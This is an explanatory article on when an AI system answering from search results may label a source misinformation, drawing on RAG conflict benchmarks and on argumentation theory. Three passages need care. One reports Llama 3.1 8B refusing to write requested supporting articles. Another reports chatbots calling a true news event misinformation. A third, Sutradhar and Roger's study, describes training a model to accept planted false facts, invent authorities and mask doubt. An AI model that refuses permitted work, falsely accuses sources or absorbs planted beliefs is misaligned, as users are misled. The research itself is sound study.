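# Labelling a source as misinformation using only the retrieved documents

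## What the rule says and the terms it uses

Many AI systems now search the web, or a private collection of documents, before they answer a question. The documents often disagree, and a system that has to write a single answer must deal with the disagreement. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage. One page in the search results has 37, another has 38, and a third adds three countries to a 2022 total of 32 to reach 35. At most one of these numbers can be current. What would entitle the system to call one of the pages false?

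Under the retrieved-evidence rule, a system may attribute a disagreement to misinformation only when the documents it has retrieved show a claim to be false. Anything the system learned about the claim in training does not count, however high its confidence. *From Facts to Conclusions* (Jain, Mehrishi and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this rule in its instructions for a language model. "Misinformation" here means false information regardless of intent, so it includes a misprinted date as well as a fabricated one.

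### Search results, memory and the cutoff

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the technique of answering from search results. A search component takes the query and returns some documents, called the retrieved set. A language model then receives the query and these documents and writes the answer.

The retrieved documents are usually fragments. In Cattan and colleagues' data, each search result consists of a web address, a page title, Google's short snippet, a publication date if there is one, and the 512-token passage that best matches the query. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so the passage is a few hundred words long. A query has 9.2 results on average, and any proof that a claim is false has to come from them.

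A language model can also state many facts from its training without a retrieved document. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It becomes outdated because the training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of conflicting information in language processing, gives a simple example. The model's memory has Andy Jassy as the head of Amazon Web Services, while a retrieved document has Matt Garman, who started in June 2024. A system that relied on its memory would label the correct document false.

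That is a conflict between a document and a memory. The labels below concern conflicts among the documents themselves, which are fairly common. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google returned conflicting evidence.

### The five labels

Documents can disagree for reasons other than falsehood. Cattan and colleagues sorted the reasons for disagreement into types, added a type for sets of documents that don't conflict, and matched each type with the response a person would normally give.

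| Conflict type | When it applies | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The documents give the same answer, apart from wording or level of detail | When did the Titanic set sail? "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" | A direct answer, with no hedging |
| Complementary information | The answers differ, but one person could accept all of them | What does "CI" mean in the police? Confidential informant; circle inspector | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
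| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | The answers are incompatible and the matter is subjective or contested | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Report the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | The answers are incompatible because the facts changed over time | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? 37, 38 or 35 | Give the up-to-date answer; older figures are optional |
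| Misinformation | The answers are incompatible and at least one source is likely false, misleading or inaccurate | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page has the wrong date | Disregard the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones |

The label determines what happens to a source in the final answer. For the query "Who has the biggest airport?", King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia is the largest by area, and Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. Under the complementary label, the answer includes both, each with its measure. A system that labelled them a factual contradiction would leave one out. For the number of people who have visited the International Space Station, Cattan and colleagues approve an answer that gives 279 as of March 2024 and mentions 258 as an older figure, from May 2022. They reject one that presents 258 and "over 260" as conflicting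 claims.

So the same-sex marriage pages do not get the misinformation label, even though at least two of the three numbers are wrong today. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, distinguish conflicts over time, where every piece of evidence was true at its own date, from misinformation, which requires that something was incorrect to begin with.

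When Cattan and colleagues gave models the correct label along with the documents, the share of answers with the expected behaviour rose by an average of 24 points compared with an ordinary RAG prompt. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the same five labels and shorten the definition of misinformation to a factual question on which some sources are wrong.

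Misinformation has the harshest consequence of the five, because the source drops out of the answer. Jain and colleagues go further in their own table of expected behaviours, where the system should reject or correct the claim and briefly explain why it is wrong. If the label were mistaken, the system would then both hide a good source and tell the reader that a true statement is false.

### The wording of the rule

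Jain and colleagues tested models under three prompts of very different lengths. The rule is in the longest, a "strict" prompt of 1,965 words that divides the work into three stages. The model first assesses each document separately, then chooses one conflict label for the set, then writes the answer. Parts of the rule appear in each of the first two stages.

The instruction at the document stage is "Do not correct the snippet. Judge only what is written." The model must not use outside facts or its parametric knowledge. If a page gives the wrong year for an event, the model must record that year as what the page reports.

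At the labelling stage, the model should use the misinformation label "sparingly", and only when the retrieved documents provide "a clear basis" for calling a claim false or misleading on the question asked. A later line also requires the claim to be false or misleading "relative to stronger evidence". The message containing the query and documents limits the model to the retrieved snippets as evidence, so the ban on outside knowledge applies to the whole task.

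Both parts are necessary. Without the instruction about snippets, a model could correct a wrong year in its notes without saying so, and the disagreement would disappear before the labelling stage. Without the threshold on the label, a model could copy every snippet faithfully and then use its memory to decide which source to label as misinformation.

The two shorter prompts omit parts of the rule. The 195-word version lists the five labels and bars outside knowledge, but it sets no threshold for calling something misinformation. The 40-word version has no labels and contains only an instruction to answer from the retrieved documents.

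Even the strict prompt doesn't define a "clear basis". Its closest thing to a definition of "stronger" evidence is a list of source types that count as credible, which is a fairly crude way to decide which of two specific claims is false.

### Two definitions of misinformation

Cattan and colleagues apply the label when a source contains information that is likely false, and their definition does not require another document to show that it is false. In the example in their classification prompt, the query is about the capital of Israel, and one source "correctly" gives Jerusalem while another "incorrectly" gives Tel Aviv. A model cannot tell from these two search results which answer is correct, so it must already have the answer from elsewhere. Jerusalem's status is also disputed.

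In practice the gap may be narrower than the definition suggests, because the dataset's annotators had to write down the correct answer from the search results whenever they chose the misinformation label. But finding the correct answer in the search results is a weaker requirement than finding evidence there that the other answer is wrong.

Jain and colleagues' strict prompt defines a claim as misinformation when it is incorrect or misleading compared with other, more credible evidence in the same set. The prompt adds this relative definition below the older, absolute one, which it keeps. Their table of conflict types also still uses an absolute definition, describing misinformation as a source that provides incorrect, misleading or fabricated claims. A new prompt would do better to include only the relative definition, because a model given both could reasonably interpret the absolute one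 as permission to use information from outside the set.

The dataset of Yang and colleagues is at the other extreme, because the researchers decide what is false before any model sees the documents. The metadata gives each piece of evidence in a misinformation conflict an accuracy label. For some of their scientific questions, the researchers start from real findings and use GPT-5 to write opposing evidence in a matching style. One question is whether activating the enzyme AMPK, for instance with the drug metformin, reduces established lung fibrosis in mice. One passage reports that it does. Two others support the opposite answer, and one of these argues that metformin is unlikely to reverse established fibrosis. The metadata marks the first passage true and the other two false.

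That is a sensible way to build a test, since the experimenters need to know the right answer, but it would be a poor way to justify a label. A reader with only those three passages has no grounds for calling the majority false, and would more naturally report that the research outcomes conflict. Under the retrieved-evidence rule, that reader is right to do so, even though two of the passages are false.

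Conversely, a true claim can receive the misinformation label under the relative definition if the stronger-looking documents in a set are mistaken. Jain and colleagues say their labels describe the supplied evidence, "not world truth".

A label can therefore change when the set changes. Suppose one page dates the opening of a bridge to 1931, another dates it to 1932, and neither offers anything more. At least one page is wrong, but the proper verdict is "unresolved", meaning that the documents contradict each other on a fact and the set does not settle it. If a 1931 newspaper report of the opening ceremony is then added to the set, there is evidence against the page that gives 1932, and that page can be labelled misinformation even though its text is the same.

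None of the five labels is specifically for the unresolved case. Under the strict prompt, it would count as conflicting opinions or research outcomes, a label that in that prompt covers any mutually exclusive claims about the same thing at the same time. The label is slightly awkward here because the year a bridge opened is not really an opinion, but the response is still about right, since the system reports both dates and does not pick one.

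### The disagreement, the document and the publisher

"This source is misinformation" can mean that a false claim explains the disagreement among the retrieved documents, that a particular document is false, or that its publisher is unreliable. People easily shift from one meaning to another, but each requires quite different evidence.

The rule is about disagreement between the retrieved documents. In the scheme of Jain and colleagues, the conflict label applies to the query and its retrieved set as a whole. Each document gets one of three other verdicts, none of which means "false": supports, partially supports or irrelevant. In the strict prompt, "supports" means that the snippet answers the query directly and decisively, so a page with the wrong date can receive it. To annotate their benchmark, the researchers added an instruction to mark contradictory evidence as partially supporting,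 so that it would be kept for the stage where the model compares documents.

Still, a system that uses the misinformation label can hardly avoid saying something about a document. The strict prompt requires the answer to identify the false claim and correct it from more credible documents in the set. The rule supports this only for the specific claim. A page that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge may be right about its length, designer and cost. The search engine retrieved documents to answer a question about the year, so the set will probably contain nothing on those other points.

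The rule never allows a verdict on the publisher. The strict prompt can cause confusion here because it also requires the model to grade each document's source as high or low quality. Government and university sites, peer-reviewed journals, reputable encyclopedias and major news outlets count as high, while blogs, unverified forums, marketing pages and social media count as low. Jain and colleagues describe the grade recorded in their dataset as a coarse label derived from the web address and say it does not rank the credibility of publishers. Yet the prompt requires the model to cite high-credibility sources first and to correct false claims with "more credible" documents, so a publisher's reputation does affect which evidence counts as stronger.

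It is defensible to consider a publisher's reputation when weighing two claims, but not to judge the publisher by the result, because one error in a passage selected for one query is not a representative sample of what it publishes. Sometimes reputation cannot help even with weighing the claims. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on contradictory passages that all came from Wikipedia. Because the passages share a source, a system could not use Wikipedia's reputation to tell which of them is wrong.

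## Why a model's own knowledge is weak ground for calling a source false

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours an editor at *Wired* asked several AI systems about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes ChatGPT as also attributing the confusion to "social media misinformation", among other causes. He adds that Claude and Google's system did not make the mistake.

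The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its training data could not have covered the event. But the Tow Center doesn't think the cutoff fully explains the error. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that it was inconsistent about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson similarly explained that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may have spent less computation on it.

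A failure to search explains why a system lacked the news, but not why it made an accusation of misinformation, since a system with no relevant documents could have answered that it had no information on the matter. The retrieved-evidence rule would forbid the accusation even if the capture had been a hoax, because an empty retrieved set cannot show that anything is false.

### Knowledge without dates

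A retrieved page often has a publication date, so a reader can see that a page from 2022 is no evidence about 2024. Information a model learned in training has no reliable date. A model may state who runs a company without any indication of whether that was last correct a month or five years before its training cutoff.

Even when an answer includes a date, the system may not draw the obvious conclusion from it. Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". CJR accepts that as technically accurate, but Maduro's status in late 2025 was no reason to dismiss a report about January 2026.

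Developers publish training cutoffs, which help a little. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5. The model was released on 9 June 2026, so its knowledge was already more than four months out of date. A cutoff also describes the training data as a whole, and the most recent text on an obscure subject may be much older.

### Where the knowledge ends

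A model that knew the limits of its knowledge could at least avoid judging later claims. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models know these limits, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. One question asked the model to choose the correct value from a short list. Another listed each value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with an admission that it was guessing. The researchers measured accuracy on the 1,340 facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would get about 27% of these right.

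They then estimated when each model's knowledge ended and when its claims to knowledge ended. The first date is the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. The second is the last quarter in which the model claimed to know facts at least half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, knowledge ended in the second quarter of 2021 and the claims ended seven quarters later, in the first quarter of 2023. Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023. The model claimed to know 22% of the facts from after its measured boundary, although its accuracy on them was close to chance.

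GPT-5 did much better. Both of its dates fell in the third quarter of 2024, matching its stated cutoff, and it claimed to know essentially none of the later facts. It underclaimed instead, getting 76% of the facts right but claiming to know only 38%. When it did claim knowledge, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama-3.3-70B and 38% for the small model Qwen3-8B. So overclaiming is not inevitable, and the leading models of late 2026 may report their limits more accurately still.

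That would solve only part of the problem, because a model that can give its training cutoff to the month may still be unable to identify which of its facts have since become false. Qian and colleagues did not test such facts, since the inflation rate for June 2023, as first published, never changes.

Models also perform poorly on recent claims in general, at least somewhat older models. In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to judge claims as true or false, with "Unknown" also allowed, and compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025. GPT-4o's score on the main measure, F1, fell from 70.07 to 48.74. F1 here is out of 100 and gives equal weight to performance on true and on false claims. The correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the truth fell from 0.405 to −0.022, which is no better than guessing. It answered "Unknown" for 29% of the later claims,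 up from 7.5%, but should have done so far more often.

All seven models did worse on the later claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest drop, from 72.91 to 64.36. The later claims may also have been harder in other ways, so the cutoff may not explain the whole drop. When Yang, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4o a web search tool, it corrected 53% of its errors. They tested the tool only on claims the model had first got wrong, so the result doesn't show how often searching would make a correct verdict incorrect.

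### A basis the reader cannot inspect

If a system calls one page false because of another page, the reader can open both, but if it relies on memory, the reader has no source to check. The reader could ask the model for its reasons, but these may be weak. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers showed a model 800 AI-generated false claims about eight events from after its training cutoff, and the model gave a verdict on each claim and named the basis for it.

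The researchers then drew 240 of the claims at random for their main experiment. The model had given general knowledge as its basis for 122 of them, for instance that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips. It had reported no reliable basis for 108, a resemblance to a familiar conspiracy theory for nine, and specific facts from training for one.

General knowledge is a reasonable ground for doubting a bizarre claim, but a much worse one for rejecting a claim that is only surprising, such as the capture of a head of state by a foreign army. Someone who sees only the word "misinformation" cannot tell whether the model rejected a bizarre claim or a surprising one.

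Explanations can also be fluent and wrong. Training a model on many invented articles that treat a falsehood as true can make the model believe it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, adapted this technique to produce a single model that would accept any false fact placed in a special tag in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 invented facts, then tested it on false facts it had not seen in training.

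On simple questions, the share of responses that relied on the false fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% to 86%. In one example, the model presented a false fact as its own established knowledge, invented authorities to support it, and dismissed the true fact as outdated. The model's scores on three standard tests of ability did not measurably change.

The researchers also used a method that translates the model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original model these words appeared far more often when it processed a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones.

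Sutradhar and Roger planted these beliefs deliberately in a small model, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces false beliefs. But it does show that a model with a false belief can still sound confident, give plausible supporting details and score well on tests, and a reader of ordinary answers has little else to judge by.

### How a memory check rejects updates

People add retrieval to a language model largely because its knowledge is incomplete and out of date. Using that same knowledge to decide which documents to believe is therefore circular. In the earlier Amazon Web Services example, the model remembers Andy Jassy as the head, but a search could return both an old page that names Jassy and a recent one that names Matt Garman.

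1. The two pages disagree, so the system has to explain the disagreement.
2. It compares each page with its memory. The old page matches and the recent one does not.
3. It labels the recent page misinformation and drops it.
4. It answers "Andy Jassy" and cites the old page, so the answer appears to come from the documents.

The comparison in step 2 added no evidence. The model learned about Jassy from pages like the old one, possibly from that page itself, so the system has counted one outdated source twice. Retrieving more documents would not help, because if ten recent pages named Garman, the same comparison would reject all ten.

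The same problem arises whenever a retrieved claim contradicts the model's memory. The claim may be an error, which the system should reject, or an update, which it should accept. The model cannot tell which from memory alone, because an update is a true claim that conflicts with what used to be true. It needs outside evidence, such as a date or a company announcement. A check strict enough to remove every error that contradicts memory will therefore also remove every update that does.

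A model's training data cannot show which subjects have changed since the cutoff, so the model cannot identify which ones to exempt. It could estimate that companies change chief executives more often than rivers change course, which would help somewhat, but it still could not determine whether a particular executive had left.

Memory can also interfere earlier, during the search. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system that first has a language model write an imaginary article about a claim and then searches for documents similar to it. They asked the model, Llama 3.1 8B, for articles supporting each claim and for articles opposing it. The two versions led to quite different evidence, with a similarity of 0.42 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets of documents).

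For some claims that it judged false, the model refused to write a supporting article. Its own knowledge could therefore bias the retrieved set before anyone applied a labelling rule. The final verdicts in the experiment were fairly stable even though the documents differed, so the practical effect may be small.

### When accurate evidence contradicts the model

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAVE, a test of how often models hold on to a wrong belief when shown good evidence. The researchers first asked each of seven models about a claim several times without any documents. If the model gave the same verdict every time, they counted it as confident. They also checked whether the verdict was correct, which gives four possible states: confident and right, confident and wrong, uncertain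 and right, and uncertain and wrong.

The researchers then gave the model evidence that contradicted its verdict. When the verdict was wrong, they supplied accurate evidence, and the correction rate is the share of these verdicts that became right. When the verdict was right, they supplied false evidence, and the persistence rate is the share that stayed right. They made the false evidence by using GPT-4o to change names or meanings in genuine evidence from three collections of fact-checked claims.

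A separate part of PAVE contains 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the cutoffs of all seven models. The researchers kept only claims that the models got wrong without evidence, so the initial error rate is 100% by design and doesn't measure how often models deny new events. But because every claim is true and the only verdicts are "support" and "refute", each error was a model calling a true claim false.

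| Model | Confident and right: verdict survives false evidence | Confident and wrong: accurate evidence corrects verdict | New events: still wrong after accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% | 11.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 26.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% | 44.0% |
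| Llama3-8B | 30.0% | 30.8% | 2.7% |

The last column is the most relevant to the retrieved-evidence rule. Even when given accurate evidence, five of the seven models still rejected more than 40% of the true claims. The models were also confident in many of their initial errors. GPT-4o-mini had given the same wrong verdict every time on 86% of the new claims, and Phi-4 on 95%, so repeating the question would not have revealed that the models were judging events they knew nothing about.

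Llama3-8B's result in that column looks excellent, but the model also abandoned 70% of its confident, correct verdicts when given false evidence. It may accept new claims mainly because it accepts most of the text it is given about unfamiliar events. That can't be the full explanation, because accurate evidence corrected only 31% of its confident errors about older claims.

Sun and colleagues combine the two rates into a margin, the correction rate plus the persistence rate minus one. It is positive when accurate evidence corrects a model more often than false evidence misleads it. Of the models in the table, only DeepSeek-V3 (+0.235) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.085) had a positive margin. Size seems to help, since a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached +0.50. Current models may do considerably better than any in the table.

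PAVE tests a model's memory against evidence that all supports the same answer. It excludes conflicts within the retrieved evidence, which is where the misinformation label applies. If the documents disagreed, a model could find support for its outdated belief in one of them and might be even harder to correct, but PAVE does not test this.

### The case for using memory

The persistence rates also support using a model's own knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 kept 72% of its confident, correct verdicts when the evidence was false. In those cases its memory protected the reader from a bad document, and a system that followed the retrieved-evidence rule would have lost that protection. Some designs try to avoid this loss by combining memory with documents.

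Models can also check facts fairly well without documents. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, compared 18 methods on nine datasets. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the percentage chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 50. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0 without documents. Three much smaller models averaged 77.5 when given the top five Google snippets for each claim, and 72.0 when asked for a judgement without them.

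A large model working from memory did better than a small model with a search engine. The comparison would be more informative if it included GPT-4.1 with search. Many of the claims also concern stable facts, such as which country Zürich is in, so a model doesn't need recent information to judge them.

A model judging claims from memory can also be cautious. When Bakke and Heggelund had Llama 3.1 8B judge 500 claims this way, it chose "Not Enough Evidence" for 47% of them. It called 133 claims false, and the version of the system with retrieved evidence also called 81% of those false. But that version called two-thirds of all the claims false, so much of the agreement would have occurred by chance.

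### Average accuracy and the single verdict

A model's memory can be accurate on average and still be wrong in most of the cases where it contradicts a document. Those cases are not a random sample of questions, because they exclude all the easy ones, which the memory and the document both get right.

Let *m* be the share of yes-or-no questions on which the memory is right and *d* the share on which the document is right, and assume that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The memory is the one that is right in this share of disagreements:

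*m*(1 − *d*) / [*m*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *m*)]

If a model's memory is right on 90% of questions and the retrieved documents are right on 95%, the two disagree on 14% of questions. Only the memory is right on 4.5% of all questions, and only the documents are right on 9.5%, so the memory is right in about a third of the disagreements. If the documents are right on only 80% of questions, the memory is right in 69% of the disagreements.

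A reader therefore needs to know how reliable the memory and the documents each are on the particular question, but the answer gives neither figure. The memory's reliability, *m*, also varies between questions, which an average doesn't show. It may be close to 1 for the capital of France and close to 0 for who holds a post that changed hands last month. In practice, errors in the memory and the documents are probably not independent, since a model may have learned a false claim from the same website that the search returns.

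A model's confidence, measured by whether it gives the same verdict every time, is less help than one might expect. Sun and colleagues report that, on older claims and without evidence, DeepSeek-V3 was right 64% of the time overall and 65% of the time when its verdicts were consistent. GPT-4o-mini's figures were the same. The difference was larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 60% overall and 72% when consistent, but more than a quarter of its consistent verdicts were still wrong.

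Only someone who already has the correct answers can tell the four states in PAVE apart. Readers normally get one answer, and from that they can't distinguish a confident, correct verdict from a confident, wrong one. They also can't do what a researcher can, which is to remove the documents and see whether the verdict changes, a test that at least shows whether it depended on them.

### Instructions about events after the cutoff

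Developers can use the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell it how to treat events after its training cutoff. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July. The company's published prompt describes these events as happening after the model's training cutoff, so the model's only information about them comes from the prompt. If a user asks, Claude should confirm the suspension "accurately and matter-of-factly" and should not deny it. It should also look for newer information when it can search, because the situation may have changed again.

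In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted this passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 and said its purpose was to prevent incorrect answers about the episode. Like the retrieved-evidence rule, the instruction gives a written source priority over the model's memory, and it allows for the notice itself going out of date. But Anthropic wrote the notice for one event it already knew users would ask about, and such a notice cannot cover news that breaks after Anthropic has written the prompt.

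## What counts as proof of falsity inside a retrieved set

In the earlier example, one page dates a bridge's opening to 1931 and another to 1932. The contradiction counts equally against both dates, and the bridge may have opened in 1930. To call one page wrong, a system needs other evidence in the set that counts more against one date than the other.

Language models have often favoured one of two conflicting passages without giving a reason. *ECON* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gave models pairs of passages that supported different answers to the same question. Claude 3 Sonnet chose without a reason 23.7% of the time, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so 38.1% of the time. Models that already had a belief about the answer were much more likely to settle the conflict from their own knowledge. These models are now old and newer ones may be more careful, but the retrieved-evidence rule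 still has to prevent choices made without a reason.

### What can break the tie

Several kinds of evidence can favour one claim over another. For the two bridge pages they would look like this, roughly from strong to weak:

| Evidence in the set | Example |
|---|---|
| Correction | The publisher of the 1932 page adds a notice that the year should be 1931 |
| Primary record | A newspaper from 1931 describes the opening ceremony |
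| Origin of the error | Another page shows that the bridge opened in 1931 and its approach road in 1932 |
| Self-contradiction | The 1932 page also describes traffic crossing the bridge in 1931 |
| Better-placed source | The 1931 date comes from the authority that runs the bridge, the 1932 date from a travel blog |
| Majority | Three pages give 1931 and one gives 1932 |

A correction is the strongest proof of falsity in a retrieved set because it identifies the false claim and replaces it. It also comes from the publisher that made the error, which has little reason to invent a mistake. A retraction can be much weaker proof. When a journal withdraws a study because its data were unreliable, the study no longer supports its finding, but the finding may still be true.

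A primary record comes from someone with direct access to the event, so there are fewer steps at which an error could enter. But it has to record the event itself. A programme printed a week before a ceremony shows only when the organisers planned to hold it. A system should also distinguish the record from a later page that describes it, because whoever wrote the page may have misread the record.

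Unlike most proof of falsity, self-contradiction needs no second document. It proves that something in the document is false, but not which statement. In one of the Wikipedia contradictions that Hou and colleagues collected, one passage puts the number of monks who know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse at three, and another puts it at two. An article that contained both numbers would be a poor source for either, and a reader would not know which to reject.

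Some contradictions appear only after a calculation. One passage in the same collection says that 1,959 people were aboard the *Lusitania* and 1,195 died, which implies 764 survivors and contradicts another passage's figure. About 36% of the 253 examples need some reasoning of this kind. People also commonly see contradictions where there are none. When Hou and colleagues examined 261 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to mark inconsistencies, they confirmed only 130.

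A source can be better placed to know a fact without being more reputable. The authority that runs a bridge is well placed to know when it opened, while a respected national newspaper may have copied the date from somewhere else. A well-placed source can also have a motive to mislead. A company knows its own accident record better than anyone, but it may want to understate it, so a reader might prefer an inspector's report.

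### The *Prison Break* dates

Cattan and colleagues illustrate the misinformation label with a question about when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out. According to one page, the season premiered on April 4, 2017, ended on May 30, 2017 and had nine episodes. Another page gives May 30, 2017 as the release date. Cattan and colleagues treat April 4 as correct. Could a system with no other information about the series reach the same conclusion from these two passages?

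The retrieved documents could probably show that one page is wrong, because May 30 appears in both. The page with two dates gives May 30 as the date of the final episode, which suggests that whoever wrote the other page, or some earlier page, mistook the end of the season for the beginning. This is an inference, since Cattan and colleagues give no cause for the error, but there are good reasons to accept it.

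An exact match with the date of the finale would be expected if someone confused the start and end of the season, but unlikely from a random slip, which could have produced almost any other date.

The explanation also works in only one direction. If the season had premiered on May 30, the page with two dates would have listed the premiere date as the finale and also invented an April premiere. That requires two errors instead of one, and nothing in the other passage suggests a source for the April date.

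Finally, the page with two dates is consistent with itself. April 4 to May 30 is exactly eight weeks, which fits nine weekly episodes. The passage doesn't mention a weekly schedule, so this check relies on general knowledge about television, but not on any memory of when this season came out.

The set contains evidence against one particular date, but that evidence is not conclusive. "Released" could refer to something other than the first broadcast, in which case both pages might be correct. A system should rule out such differences in scope before it considers misinformation. If the page with two dates had given only April 4, the set would have contained two dates with no evidence against either. The right verdict would then have been "unresolved", even though April 4 would have been just as true.

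An explanation of an error is worth little unless it gives the reader something specific to check, such as what happened on the wrong date. A page that only warns that "many websites get this date wrong" repeats the disagreement.

### Evidence against a claim and evidence against its source

Accepting a claim because a page contains it is usually reasonable, but later information can make it unreasonable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible and the information that overturns it a defeater. Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater in *Defeasible Reasoning*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the grounds do not support the conclusion, which may still be true.

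In Pollock's example, someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then reports that not all swans are white. His testimony is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Simon, who is very reliable, then warns that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's testimony, but it is not evidence that he is wrong about swans, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

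Evidence that a document is unreliable does not show that its claims are false. Suppose a retrieved set contains a biography that gives a date of birth, and a news report that the website publishing it fabricates its biographies. A system should stop relying on the biography, but the date may still be correct, perhaps because the fabricator copied the one fact that was easy to find. The misinformation label would be wrong because the set does not show that the date is false. The system could instead answer that it has no reliable source for the date.

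Undercutting can still help settle a disagreement when the set contains a rival claim. In the swan example, Simon's warning restores the belief that all swans are white, because the observations behind it remain and the only objection is gone. Similarly, if something undercuts the page that says the bridge opened in 1932, the page that says 1931 is unopposed. The bridge cannot have opened in both years, so whatever supports 1931 now counts against 1932.

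The case against 1932 is then only as strong as the support for 1931. If the remaining page is an anonymous blog, the system has replaced two conflicting dates with one weakly supported date. A common mistake is to show in detail that one page is unreliable and then treat the other as proven.

Rebuttal, unlike undercutting, is always mutual. The 1931 page gives as much reason to reject 1932 as the 1932 page gives to reject 1931. Pollock describes people in a windowless room who hear from Jones that it is raining and then from Smith, who is just as reliable, that it is not. He concludes that they should withhold belief about the weather, and calls the situation collective defeat. The equivalent in a retrieved set is the "unresolved" verdict.

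### Why silence is not refutation

Suppose one page reports that a company has a factory in Ghana, and nine other pages about the company do not mention it. Concluding from this that the report is false would be an argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it.

Arguments from ignorance are sometimes good. Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) examines both respectable and fallacious uses. According to an article in Rozenberg Quarterly, Walton considers such an argument reasonable if someone would have found evidence of the claim had it been true. The book chapter *Arguing from Ignorance* gives two conditions, an extensive search and a "closed world".

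The second condition comes from research on databases. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, contrasted two ways a question-answering system can treat a statement it cannot prove. Under the open-world assumption, the system draws no conclusion, while under the closed-world assumption it treats the statement as false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of a flight database. If the database does not list a flight at a certain time, a traveller can infer that there is none, because by convention the database lists every flight.

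No such convention applies to search results. A passage about the company's founder may match the query even though its writer had no reason to mention Ghana. The set may also omit documents that the search found, and these could contain the missing information. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which nearly all the sets from live web searches contain only five of the ten documents retrieved, two from the top half of the ranking and three from the bottom half.

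Silence counts as proof of falsity when a passage contains a complete list. If a company's annual report includes a list of factories explicitly described as complete, and none is in Ghana, the report contradicts a claim that the company has a factory there. A system would also have to check that the passage includes the whole list, since a cut-off after a few hundred words could easily remove the last entries.

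A documented search also deserves more weight than silence. A historian who reports reading a complete parish register without finding a baptism is making a positive statement about a search, which passes Walton's test. The statement "there is no evidence that the baptism took place" is weaker because the reader cannot tell whether anyone looked. Under the strict prompt described earlier, which Mishra and colleagues also use, a snippet that reports no evidence counts only as partial support for an answer.

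*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) makes the distinction unusually explicit. Saeed and Razniewski had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model, GPT-4.1 nano, then checked claims from a sample of the articles against Wikipedia and other selected websites. It could judge each claim supported, refuted or, if the evidence did not settle it, insufficient.

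The instructions allow "refuted" only if the evidence contains an explicit statement incompatible with the claim. If the claim is that a school opened in 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the claim is refuted. If the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes, the evidence is insufficient. It is also insufficient if the claim is that the Bauhaus influenced the curriculum and the evidence reads "There is no mention of Bauhaus".

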